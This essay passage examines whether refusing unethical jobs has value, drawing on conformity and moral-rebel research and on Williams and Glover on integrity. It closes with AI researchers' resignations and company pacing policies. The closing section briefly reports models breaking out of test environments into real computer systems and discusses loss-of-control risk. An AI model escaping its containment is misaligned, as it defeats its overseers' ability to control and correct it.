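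Burger used only one refuser, who quit at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded to be let out. Volunteers may have thought this person was squeamish, whereas two people who quit after the learner's protests seem to be making a judgement about the experiment. But Miller, in a commentary on the study, argues that Burger's procedure differed too much from Milgram's for anyone to explain the result clearly. Still, the result gives the engineer a reason not to count on a lone refusal having the effect of two, and perhaps to look for someone to refuse with her.

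### Why acting is more convincing than talking

The engineer could also take the job and write articles against the missile in her spare time. Her readers might reasonably wonder how much she meant what she wrote. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that people spread beliefs more effectively when they act in ways they would have strong reason to avoid if they didn't hold those beliefs. He calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. When a woman says that a wild mushroom is safe, her neighbours have much more reason to believe she thinks so if she eats it, since a poisonous one could kill her.

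Researchers had used this idea mainly to explain religious commitment. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested it in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018) by studying a programme in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents, where volunteer organisers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Organisers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who hadn't.

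Perhaps keener organisers were more likely both to install panels and to recruit well. To check this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that some organisers' roofs were unsuitable for panels, for example because they got too little sun. An unsuitable roof stops an organiser from installing panels but shouldn't make her less enthusiastic or persuasive. When the researchers used roof suitability to isolate the effect of installing panels, they still found that it helped organisers recruit.

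They also ran three online experiments with 1,805 participants in total. In one, people read an appeal from an organiser and rated how likely they would be to install panels, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 5.1 if the organiser had installed panels himself and 4.0 if he hadn't. In another, participants also learned what the organiser thought in private. The average was 4.9 if he believed in the panels but hadn't installed any, and 2.5 if he had installed them but didn't believe in them. So an organiser's own panels helped mainly because people took them as evidence of what he believed.

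The remaining experiment covered four less common practices. One of them, buying only second-hand goods, is close to a refusal because it means not buying new ones. Organisers were again more persuasive if they did what they recommended, although participants reported only their intentions.

This suggests that the engineer will persuade more people if she turns down the salary than if she denounces the missile while designing it. But onlookers need to know what she gave up and why. A recruiter who thinks she had a better offer from a bank won't see her refusal as a sacrifice or an act of conviction. The solar study compared acting with only talking, so it doesn't show that a bigger sacrifice persuades more people than a small one.

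When the woman eats the mushroom, her neighbours learn something about the mushroom as well as about her, because she presumably knows something about mushrooms and has every reason to avoid poison. The engineer's refusal is good evidence that she thinks the missile is wrong, but weaker evidence that she is right, because fanatics make sacrifices too. Onlookers have more reason to trust her about the facts than about the ethics, especially if the firm showed her documents about the buyer.

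When a refuser visibly loses something by refusing, her opposition is more believable. But a sympathetic colleague also sees what he would lose by joining her, which can put him off. Milgram's refusers lost nothing, and he thought that was one reason others followed them.

### Resentment from people who went along

Some onlookers may understand a refusal and still dislike the refuser for it. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies that tested this. In one, participants played detective and had to choose a burglary suspect from a line-up in which the evidence pointed to the only black man. They also rated another supposed participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose anyone and called the task offensive. Participants who had accused the black suspect liked the refuser less than the obedient participant. People who had only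 observed the task did not dislike the refuser.

Monin and colleagues argued that people who had gone along expected the rebel to look down on them. In their last study, the dislike disappeared when participants first wrote about a trait or value important to them, which suggests the rebel had threatened their good opinion of themselves.

If this is right, the engineer's former classmates at the firm may resent her more than strangers do, even if they share her values. But the evidence that outsiders admire a rebel is weaker than it looks. It comes mainly from the first study, in which 60 participants either made a speech against their own views or observed the task. In the detective studies, with 49 and 117 participants, observers showed no reliable preference either way.

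Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical blog review, finds further problems. In the smaller detective study, even the obedient participants' dislike of the rebel was uncertain, because a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten if there were no real difference. The review also points out that the results of the first three studies cluster around the usual cut-off for statistical significance, whereas unbiased results from small studies should vary more. Such clustering can happen when researchers, perhaps without meaning to, choose the analyses that give the result they expected.

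A team testing many psychological findings repeated the last study online with 75 people and reported in 2015 that the replication had failed. Obedient participants again rated the rebel lower on average, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a success. Monin objected that the team had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. His objection is fair for the test of whether writing removes the resentment, but it doesn't explain why the resentment itself was hard to confirm. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists a second failed replication, from 2023. The idea that obedient people resent rebels is plausible and matches many people's experience, but these experiments haven't established it.

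Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-gooder derogation*, studied a more familiar kind of refusal, vegetarianism. They asked meat-eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave negative ones. People were more negative if they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had just imagined how vegetarians would judge them. This helps to rule out the possibility that participants disliked vegetarians for other reasons and then assumed the dislike was mutual.

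The vegetarians in Minson and Monin's studies hadn't criticised anyone, because the participants only had to imagine them. The engineer may therefore be resented even if she declines quietly. Another engineer who works on the missile may feel accused as soon as he hears that she turned the job down.

Research is divided on how people react when a colleague objects to unethical practices at work. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that research on punishment suggests they may welcome the objection because it reaffirms values they share. Other studies suggest that they will dislike the objector. Both reactions could occur within one firm. Someone in accounts might be glad that an engineer had finally objected to the sale, while the people who designed the missile with her might feel insulted.

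Giving reasons may not solve this problem. In follow-up experiments on rebels, both the refusal and the moral principle behind it seemed to contribute to people's dislike of them. If the engineer says that the buyer will use the missile on civilians, people will know what she is refusing and why, but colleagues who stay will also know what she thinks they are helping to do.

### Whether it is too late to join

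Milgram's volunteers had also gone along at first, giving shocks of up to 150 volts before the first of the two other teachers quit. Yet most of the volunteers who later stopped praised the two men, though Monin's explanation might have led us to expect resentment. One said they were men of good character.

Perhaps the reactions differed because Milgram's volunteers could still stop, while Monin's participants had already accused the suspect and couldn't take it back. Once Milgram's volunteers stopped, they were refusers too, and had little to fear from the other refusers' opinion of them. If this is right, people who can still join a refuser will be the most receptive to her. The comparison is loose, because the praise came from volunteers who had themselves stopped, and those who went on to 450 volts may have felt differently.

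Any of the firm's engineers could resign tomorrow, but a man with a mortgage who has spent ten years on the missile may not feel that he can. Milgram thought that each shock made the next one harder for a volunteer to refuse, because stopping meant admitting he had been wrong to give the earlier ones. Ten years of work on a missile would be even harder to disown. The colleagues who stay may therefore be the hardest for a resigning engineer to persuade, although they know the missile best and could do the most to delay it. A graduate who hasn't yet decided where to apply may be easier to persuade because he has no such work to disown.

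None of these experiments involved a resignation, so any advice about resigning must be tentative. But if people resent a refuser because they expect her to despise them, an engineer who quits after a year of work on the missile has an advantage over someone who never joined. She can tell her colleagues that she did the same work, for the same reasons, until she learned about the sale.

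## Is the refuser only protecting himself?

A colleague who resents the engineer may say that she refused for her own sake and never really cared about the civilians. People who make this self-protection charge may mean that her motive was concern for her own virtue, that nobody else gained from her refusal, whatever her motive, or that other people suffered because of it.

Answering one of these complaints does not always answer the others. A man who gives a stranger a kidney to win his neighbours' admiration has a poor motive, but the stranger still benefits. A doctor who resigns out of sincere concern for her patients may leave them without a doctor.

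### Concern for one's own virtue

Bernard Williams's *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* is about people who refuse to do something detestable even though refusing will certainly lead to a worse result. In one of his cases, someone invites a man to kill another, and says that if he refuses, somebody else will kill that victim and several more people. Williams calls it "a cop-out" when some philosophers avoid the problem by pointing out that people who make such threats often break their word. If the man refuses, all the threatened people will die, and accepting can't lead to anything worse. So judging only by results, he should accept if there is any chance that the killers will keep their word.

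A utilitarian who calls the man self-indulgent for refusing must mean more than that he chose a worse result for moral reasons, or the utilitarian is only repeating that he disagrees with the choice. Williams thinks the accusation is about a particular motive, which many people who produce bad results for moral reasons don't have. For example, someone who dies bravely doing what he thinks is his duty, in a project that does more harm than good, may be rash or foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent.

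Utilitarians can have the motive too. Suppose a man abandons his sick mother to raise money for famine relief, but doesn't seem to care much about the hungry either. We may suspect that he cares about, in Williams's words, "not so much other people, as himself caring about other people". His image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian moves him more than anyone's hunger does. Williams draws the same contrast in love. One man might do something reckless because he loves Isolde, and another because he likes to think of himself as a great lover, like Tristan in the legend.

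Thinking about one's own character isn't in itself self-indulgent. Someone might decide what to do by asking what a generous person would do. Williams finds this an odd way to decide, but the person is thinking about an ideal generous person, not himself. A self-indulgent man stops thinking about what other people need and thinks mainly about expressing his own generosity, and he enjoys the thought of having expressed it. A generous man may also enjoy what he does, but his pleasure comes from how things will turn out.

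Williams adds that misdirected concern changes what people do. For example, when a patient gets tired, a visitor who cares about the patient will leave, but one who cares about being a devoted friend may stay for another hour.

Williams denies that integrity is a motive, which lets him avoid the conclusion that a person who refuses with integrity must be self-indulgently concerned with himself. Generosity moves people to help, and courage enables them to act on good motives when they are afraid, but integrity does neither. Webber (2023) contrasts integrity with kindness, which rests on a disposition to protect and promote other people's interests and feelings. On Williams's view, integrity doesn't rest on any similar disposition to act on one's deepest commitments. George, the chemist who turns down the weapons job, refuses because of what chemical weapons do to people. Others can say that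 he showed integrity even though that wasn't his reason for refusing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* records the objection that people usually think integrity is worth striving for, and Williams's account makes it hard to see how they could strive for it. The objection has some merit. A man who is ashamed of always giving in to his boss may resolve to have more backbone, and nobody would call that self-indulgent. But when the boss next asks him to sign a false safety report, he should be thinking about the people who might get hurt. So Williams may be wrong that integrity isn't a virtue and still be right about what someone with integrity thinks about when he refuses.

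### "Not through me"

Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle, which allows a lie to come into the world as long as it does not come through oneself, sounds clearly self-concerned. Glover notes that a person can accept it without believing in absolute prohibitions. Such a person may judge an act to be bad entirely because of its results, and still refuse to bring them about himself. A strict consequentialist will answer that he is keeping his hands clean while other people will probably suffer for it.

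Glover tests the principle on another of Williams's examples. A traveller arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captured Indians to punish a recent protest against the government. The soldiers say that if he shoots one captive, they will free the other nineteen, and he can only accept or refuse.

Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept. He expected utilitarians to call a refusal squeamish, and replied that this charge already assumes utilitarianism is right. A non-utilitarian's horror at shooting a prisoner is more than an unpleasant sensation, because it expresses his judgement that shooting the man would be wrong. If he learned to treat such feelings as a nuisance, he would lose his sense of his moral identity.

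Glover objects that people can discount some of their moral feelings and remain themselves. Someone who feels revulsion at animal experiments may decide, after thinking about what the research contributes to medicine, that the reaction was excessive. Feelings can also outlive the beliefs behind them. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning, and his guilt may feel just like a believer's.

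Williams has a good answer to examples of this kind. A lapsed Catholic who feels guilty about missing Mass wants to be rid of the guilt altogether. But hardly anyone, even among utilitarians, wants the traveller to lose his horror of killing. They want him to keep it for the rest of his life and ignore it for one morning, and Williams doubts that people's deepest feelings can work like that. Still, his answer does more to explain why the traveller would find it hard to shoot than to show that he shouldn't.

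Glover and Williams are closer on motive than they seem. Glover imagines two explanations the traveller might give for refusing. If he says he just can't bring himself to do it, Glover sees a fine trait that has too strong a hold on him. If he says he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover compares him to the old woman with the onion. Williams can agree with both judgments, because he never thought integrity was a good motive for refusing.

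Williams does deny that "not through me" expresses such a motive. The words show that the speaker is conscious of refusing, but not why he refuses. He may fear contamination, in which case others might fairly call him a coward. He may be too proud to let anyone push him into something, which Williams considers too arbitrary a reason when innocent people's interests are at stake. Or he may have good reasons not to do the act, and be adding that threats, bribes and other people's example won't change his mind.

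Williams therefore says in a note that the thought "should not be regarded as a principle". He doesn't explain why, but the rest of his argument suggests a reason. Someone could say "not through me" about lies, blood transfusions or paying taxes, so nobody can work out from the phrase what to refuse. If the engineer says it to the recruiter, he still has to ask why she objects to the missile.

Solzhenitsyn's own words don't fit the charge well either. In the translation of his *Nobel Lecture* published by the Solzhenitsyn Center, he says that violence can hide only behind lies, and that an established regime often doesn't need to attack people because it only requires them to take part in its lies. An ordinary brave man can at least refuse, he says, but writers and artists can do more by defeating the lie, and violence will then collapse. Earlier, he calls the writer "an accomplice to all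 the evil committed in his country". So he saw refusal as the least a person could do, and he didn't think it made anyone innocent.

In *Live Not by Lies*, Solzhenitsyn addresses Russians who say that nothing can be done and are too frightened to strike or march. He recommends that they refuse to take part in lies, and hopes that enough refusals will bring the system down. Glover grants that Solzhenitsyn's example had effects in Russia that were well worth the risk. A better example for the principle would be someone who expected nothing to follow from his refusal, as Jägerstätter probably did.

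Glover also holds that we can admire a refuser's character and still think he acted wrongly. Williams asks what "wrongly" adds. If it is good that the traveller has a deep horror of killing, and he thought about the offer as such a person would, then calling his refusal wrong can't mean that he would have shot the prisoner if he had thought better, or that we should bring up children not to make that mistake. This makes Glover's verdict harder to explain, but not necessarily false. It could still mean that nineteen people died whom the traveller could have saved.

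### Expressing opposition and displaying it

The expressive argument may seem to strengthen the charge about motive. Williams says a self-indulgent person pays too much attention to expressing his own disposition, and under the expressive argument, expressing her opposition is a reason for the engineer to refuse. Adams says what we stand for matters to the moral quality of our lives, and may be part of what people have in mind when they speak of a life's meaning. Someone who wants her life to stand for something is thinking about herself. So was Muste, if he really said he held his vigil so that the country wouldn't change him.

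But what makes an act good need not be what motivates someone to do it. Consider two letters of condolence to a man whose wife has died. One describes how she taught half the village to swim. The other is mostly about how devastated the writer is and how little he has slept. Both writers express grief, but the second also displays himself as a grieving friend. The first writer was thinking about the dead woman and her husband, and probably never thought about expressing anything. A philosopher can still say that the first letter was good partly because it expressed the writer's grief.

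In the same way, the engineer can express her opposition to the missile by thinking about the civilians and saying no. If she refuses mainly to be the person who said no, she is displaying herself as the missile's opponent. Suppose the firm cancels the sale the day before she planned to turn down the job. She will be relieved if she cares about the civilians, but if she is disappointed to lose her chance to refuse, she was more interested in her own role. It would also be a bad sign if she were annoyed to hear that another engineer had refused more bravely.

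Critics make a similar complaint about virtue ethics, the view that ethics should start from what makes someone a good person. *Virtue Ethics and Social Morality* (2014) describes the objection that such theories are "problematically self-focused" because they answer every question about how to live by appealing to facts about ourselves. Here too, a defender can distinguish the theory's explanation from the person's motive. A theory may explain that kindness is valuable because of its place in a good life, but a kind woman who takes soup to her neighbour is thinking about whether he has eaten.

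This defence works better for some versions of the expressive argument than for others. On Bennett's account, the engineer refuses because the firm wants her skill to kill people, so her attention is on the firm and the civilians. Under Nozick's formula, she would score what refusing symbolises for her and add that to the total. If she reasoned like that, she would be thinking about the significance of her own act when she should be thinking about what the missile will do. The formula may be useful for analysing her decision afterwards, but it is a poor way for her to make it.

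Some thoughts about oneself are harmless, though. A graduate choosing a career may well ask what she wants her life to stand for. This is self-indulgent only if having a cause matters more to her than the cause itself. If she wants to stand with civilians in wartime, she should next find out what they need, which may be nurses or lawyers rather than refusals. She will be less eager to find out if she mainly wants to have a cause.

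The engineer can also start out with a good motive and gradually come to care more about being seen to refuse. A newspaper interviews her, then a university invites her to speak, and after a year she spends more time describing her decision than following what happened to the missile. This fits Zheng's worry that people talk about who is good instead of what causes the wrong. The engineer may not notice the change, and Williams warns that it is not at all easy to tell which motive is at work, even in one's own case.

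### What other people gain

Even if the engineer refuses entirely for the civilians' sake, a critic can still say that her refusal gave her a clear conscience but didn't help them.

Following one's conscience can be uncomfortable. According to *The Balanced View of the Value of Conscience*, the philosopher Carolyn McLeod argues that the function of conscience is to encourage people to act on their moral values, not to preserve their inner unity. Conscience can even destroy that unity. For example, a whistle-blower who values both honesty and loyalty may expose his friends at work and feel torn about it for years. The engineer has also lost a large salary. If she feels better for refusing, that doesn't show that she refused in order to feel better, just as a rescuer who sleeps well after jumping into a river to save someone didn't necessarily do it for that reason.

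But the critic's main objection is that other people gain nothing from the refusal. Adams takes this seriously, because morality seems to be about how our lives affect others, and what an act expresses usually affects others less than what it causes. He thinks this is why people call it selfish to want clean hands. He replies that the objection is wrong about which interests morality should protect. If people only wanted to compete with and use one another, they would care only about the consequences of other people's lives. But they also want partners and friends, so they care what others are for and against, because this, Adams writes, "profoundly affects the possibilities of alliance and social union with them".

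Suppose a black family learns that years ago, nearly everyone in their street signed a petition to keep black families out. The petition failed by such a wide margin that one more signature would have made no difference. The family would still care a great deal about which neighbour had refused to sign, because he is someone they can ask to look after their children. They would probably disagree with a critic who said that his refusal had benefited only himself.

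The family wants this neighbour to have been on their side, not just to believe that he was. If he had signed and later lied about it, they would have been wrong about something important to them, even if they never discovered the lie. His refusal is useful because they found out about it, but Adams has shown more than the value of communication, since their desire can be satisfied without their knowledge. Admittedly, a benefit that nobody notices is slight.

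Adams's reply works less well for the civilians. They will never live alongside the engineer, and if the missile kills them, they can't form an alliance with her. Survivors might be glad to learn that someone had refused to build it, but they might also say that they needed someone to stop it. Her refusal will probably matter more to people who may have to rely on her later, such as her friends, other engineers and her fellow citizens. A colleague considering whether to report a faulty design, for instance, has good reason to want to know what she will and won't go along with.

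Cheshire Calhoun's *Standing for something* (1995) supports the idea that such people have a stake in her refusal. According to Weithman's (1995) review, Calhoun thinks integrity is clearly a virtue, but finds it less clear why we should prize it. One of the accounts she rejects is the "clean hands" picture, on which people have integrity if they keep their own agency pure. She objects that it makes integrity only a personal virtue, when it is also a social one. On Calhoun's view, a person who stands for something isn't just looking after her own moral condition.

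However, the benefit Adams describes can't be the engineer's motive. If she refused in order to become a more attractive ally, she would be managing her reputation, and people who knew this would trust her less. Other people benefit from knowing what she is for and against only if she holds those positions regardless of what they do for her reputation.

A defender of refusing can also question whether a good act must benefit someone. If a stranger stands for a minute at the grave of a man who had no family, nobody gains anything, but few people would call the stranger selfish. If refusing is a fitting response to what the firm has asked, it too can be good without benefiting anyone.

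### When other people pay

Unlike a stranger's presence at a graveside, a refusal sometimes harms people. Adams admits that it would be selfish to always put what one's life expresses above its consequences. His limit on symbolic acts with bad consequences also suggests that a refusal can do so much harm that it no longer expresses what the refuser meant it to.

One way to find that point is to ask what the refuser could honestly say to the people who are worse off because he refused. The traveller can't tell the nineteen prisoners that he refused out of concern for them, because they would have lived if he had accepted. He can't easily say it to the twentieth either, since the soldiers will shoot that man in any case. He could truthfully say, "I couldn't kill an innocent man." This expresses a good horror of killing, but not concern for the prisoners' survival.

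The engineer's position changes in the same way when accepting would help. If the missile will kill a hundred people whatever she does, she can tell any of them that she wanted no part in it. But if she knew she could save forty of them by taking the job and working slowly, she could no longer say that she refused for the sake of all of them. She might still have another reason to refuse, such as a prohibition on building such weapons or the limits Hill places on doing a lesser evil.

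Most real cases are less clear. If she had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying the missile, and had to do five years of excellent work on it to get that chance, she would mostly be helping the firm. Declining would still be a reasonable way to side with the civilians, but it wouldn't be if the chance were one in three. No exact figure separates these cases. Whether she should decline depends on how many people she could save, how likely she is to save them, and how much harm she would have to help with in the meantime.

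What her refusal expresses also depends on what she could have known. Suppose she asks everyone she can whether an engineer could slow the project down, and they all say no. Years later she learns that a junior engineer did delay it for six months. More people died because she refused, but her refusal still expressed concern for the civilians, because she had tried to find out how to help them. If she had avoided asking because she was afraid of the answer, it would express much less concern, since she would have cared more about being able to refuse than about the consequences of refusing.

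Sometimes a refusal harms people other than the victims of the wrong. Jägerstätter's daughters grew up without their father, but his refusal still expressed opposition to Hitler's war, and their loss may even have made that opposition more striking. The refusal keeps its meaning in such cases, but the refuser has to decide whether it is worth the harm to his family. The expressive argument can't settle that, because he also has reason to express his love for his children, and he could do so by staying alive.

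### Three signs of motive

Motive matters more to an expressive act than to a rescue. A man who pulls a child out of a river to get on television has still saved the child. But if the engineer has no objection to the missile and refuses only to impress her friends, her refusal only appears to express opposition, because she has none to express. So a defender of the expressive argument can't say that her motive is irrelevant.

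Three questions may help identify the refuser's motive. Would she still refuse if nobody ever found out? Would she take part if that helped the victims more? Is she willing to refuse even if it harms her?

| What she mainly cares about | Would she refuse unseen? | Would she accept if that helped the victims more? | Would she pay a price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The civilians | Yes | Yes | Probably |
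| Her reputation | No | Only if people would admire her for it | Only if people would hear about it |
| Her image of herself | Yes | Only if it suited that image | Yes, perhaps gladly |
| Obeying a prohibition on such work | Yes | No | Yes |

An unseen refusal is good evidence that she isn't just seeking a reputation. But she could still be refusing out of vanity, since Adams notes that people can express their allegiances to themselves as well as to others. For a stricter test, we could imagine a drug that would give her a false memory of having turned the job down. If she would happily take the job and the drug, she only wanted to think of herself as someone who refused. The test would still miss a person preoccupied with her actual virtue, and not just her image of it, because she would also reject the drug.

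She is not necessarily vain either if she would refuse only in public. She may see no value in expression for its own sake and want to encourage other engineers to refuse. A refusal that nobody saw would then be pointless, and she might do more good by taking the job and giving away the salary. We can't draw a conclusion from this test without knowing what she hoped to achieve.

The best of the three tests is to ask whether she would accept the job if that helped the victims more, because it separates what is good for the civilians from what keeps her own hands clean. If she says she would take the job to save forty people, and means it, it is hard to accuse her of caring only about her own purity. But a Quaker would fail this test without being self-indulgent. He would refuse to make weapons however many people it saved, because he believes God forbids it. Glover's traveller who can't bring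 himself to shoot would fail too. And a self-indulgent utilitarian might pass because she likes to see herself as the clear-headed person who does the dirty work others are too delicate to do.

People can easily give a noble answer to a hypothetical question, so her behaviour is better evidence. If she cares about the civilians, she will probably have asked whether she could do any good inside the firm before refusing. Afterwards, she will want to know what happened to the missile and will look for other ways to help the people it threatens. If she loses interest as soon as she has refused, she probably cared most about not being involved.

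Williams allows that making a sacrifice counts as evidence against self-indulgence. He says that people can sacrifice a lot while admiring their own virtue, but that there is less room for it. That seems right, because most vain people prefer easier ways of feeling good about themselves. But a large sacrifice shows how strongly someone is motivated more than what motivates her. Men died in duels, often for the sake of their own honour. A few people enjoy suffering for a cause because it confirms their idea of themselves as martyrs. A small sacrifice proves little either, as the example of the engineer with five other job offers showed.

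Who bears the loss also matters. A man who gives up his own salary shows something about his convictions that he wouldn't show by giving up his brother's. The old woman in Dostoevsky's story kicked the other sinners away to keep her onion for herself.

A person who passes all three tests very probably cares about the victims, but many decent people would get mixed results. Someone may turn down the missile job because of the civilians and also enjoy telling the story at dinner. Williams objects to self-concern that replaces concern for others. A little vanity alongside real concern doesn't make a refusal self-indulgent, or else almost every good deed done in public would be self-indulgent too.

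### How much of the charge remains

The expressive argument is strongest as a reply to the complaint that only the refuser benefits. Other people have good reason to care where she stands, and an act can be fitting even when nobody gains from it. But her refusal still doesn't benefit the civilians, who are killed anyway.

The expressive account only partly answers the question of motive. An engineer who refuses to work on a missile can express opposition to it while thinking about the people it will kill, so refusing for expressive reasons isn't self-indulgent in itself. But no argument about refusals in general can show what moved a particular refuser. Anyone who suspects the engineer of vanity, including the engineer herself, has to look at what she does.

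The expressive argument does not answer the complaint that other people suffer for the refusal. If an engineer could make a firm's victims substantially better off by working there, her desire to express concern for them is a reason to take the job. If she still refuses, she needs a different justification, such as an absolute prohibition, and she must be able to defend it to the people she might have saved.

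## Refusing to work on artificial intelligence

Unlike the missile engineer, people who turn down jobs in artificial intelligence usually don't know what their work would do. They disagree with the people who accept such jobs about how much harm the work will cause and whether a careful person could prevent more of it by joining than by refusing.

### Why some refuse and others join

Some people object to particular uses of AI, such as an army letting a machine choose whom to kill, or a government using one to read everybody's messages, which no police force has ever had the staff to do. Others object to building the most advanced systems at all, because they think people could lose control of them. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent saw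 a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the risks are serious and builds the systems anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anthropic plans to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

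Critics say this is far too optimistic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says slowing down is no answer: "You need to stop the car!" Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A prospective employee has to decide how far to trust this statement, and The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

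### What one person can change

An AI company that loses a researcher can hire another, and if it can't, its rivals will carry on. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies now, so the AI a programmer helped build may be able to partly replace him if he leaves.

Even a whole company may not change much by slowing down alone. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

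Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

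These models describe company policy, not resignations, and an exceptional researcher might matter more than an average one. But hardly anyone controls something as significant as Anthropic's training schedule, so a typical refusal would presumably change the date by much less than two days.

One person's choice could still matter if the stakes are as high as the refusers believe. With about eight billion people alive, a choice that changed the chance of extinction by one in ten million would save or lose 800 lives on average, eight times as many as the missile will kill. But nobody can measure a change that small, or even be confident whether joining or refusing would make things safer. In that respect AI researchers are more like Bonhoeffer than like the engineer.

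### Google and Project Maven

The best-known refusal in the industry was a collective one by Google employees. Google had agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

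In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped those restrictions, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

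The employees named the wrong, made their demands to the person who could end Google's part in it, and got most of what they wanted. They also satisfied Hill's condition that real opposition should come before gestures. Most of them risked little, because a company can't easily dismiss 3,000 people at once. The dozen who resigned gave up more, but their campaign had a good chance of success, so their case doesn't help much in judging whether a hopeless refusal has value.

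If the protest was worthwhile only for its results, later events make it less valuable, since the drone project continued and the pledge lasted less than seven years. Someone who left because she wanted no part in drone warfare still took no part in it. But an employee who stayed because of the pledge had to decide again in 2025, after the company had shown that its promise could expire.

### Resigning in public

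On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

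Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Critics often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon was more believable because he could no longer gain from Anthropic's share price, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he had barely begun to earn the fortune he gave up.

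Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was objecting to the race itself, not reporting misconduct. The imaginary engineer with a document for the export regulator ought to stay until she has copied it. Coxon had no such document, and what worried him was already widely known, so he didn't have her reason to stay.

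In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complains that the researcher didn't explain what anyone was supposed to do about the danger. By Chrisman and Hubbs's standard that would be a serious fault, since a protester has to call for some redress. But in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Though vague for a policy proposal, that is clear enough to meet their standard for a protest.

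Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Earlier resignations with similar warnings reached far fewer people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", about 6 million people saw his post. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post reached so many more people because people still working at the companies publicly agreed with him.

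Evan Hubinger was the first to do so, replying within an hour and a half, according to the times on the posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

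This looks like Asch's experiment, in which one dissenter helped people say what they already believed. Many employees had said some of it before. In July, 1,386 of them, from several companies, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The colleagues who replied to Coxon also do not seem to have resented him, though Monin's research might suggest they would. But any who felt insulted may have kept quiet, and the others gave up much less by agreeing with him than they would have by leaving too.

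The day after publishing his call for a slower pace, Amodei said on television that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention, which the company heads' statements increased. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, though according to paddo, Sanders was already drafting it.

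It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so people had other reasons to be alarmed. His resignation clearly succeeded as communication and may have affected policy, which makes it poor evidence for the expressive claim. Sharma's resignation is a better test because it reached far fewer people. Those who admire Coxon only for his 169 million views should find little to admire in Sharma.

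The earlier resignations also show that leaving can have different public meanings. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. He objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than to building advanced AI, whereas Coxon condemned both companies. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and wrote in September that Coxon was right about what researchers believed. Turner didn't say in that post why he had left, so it isn't enough evidence to call his departure a protest.

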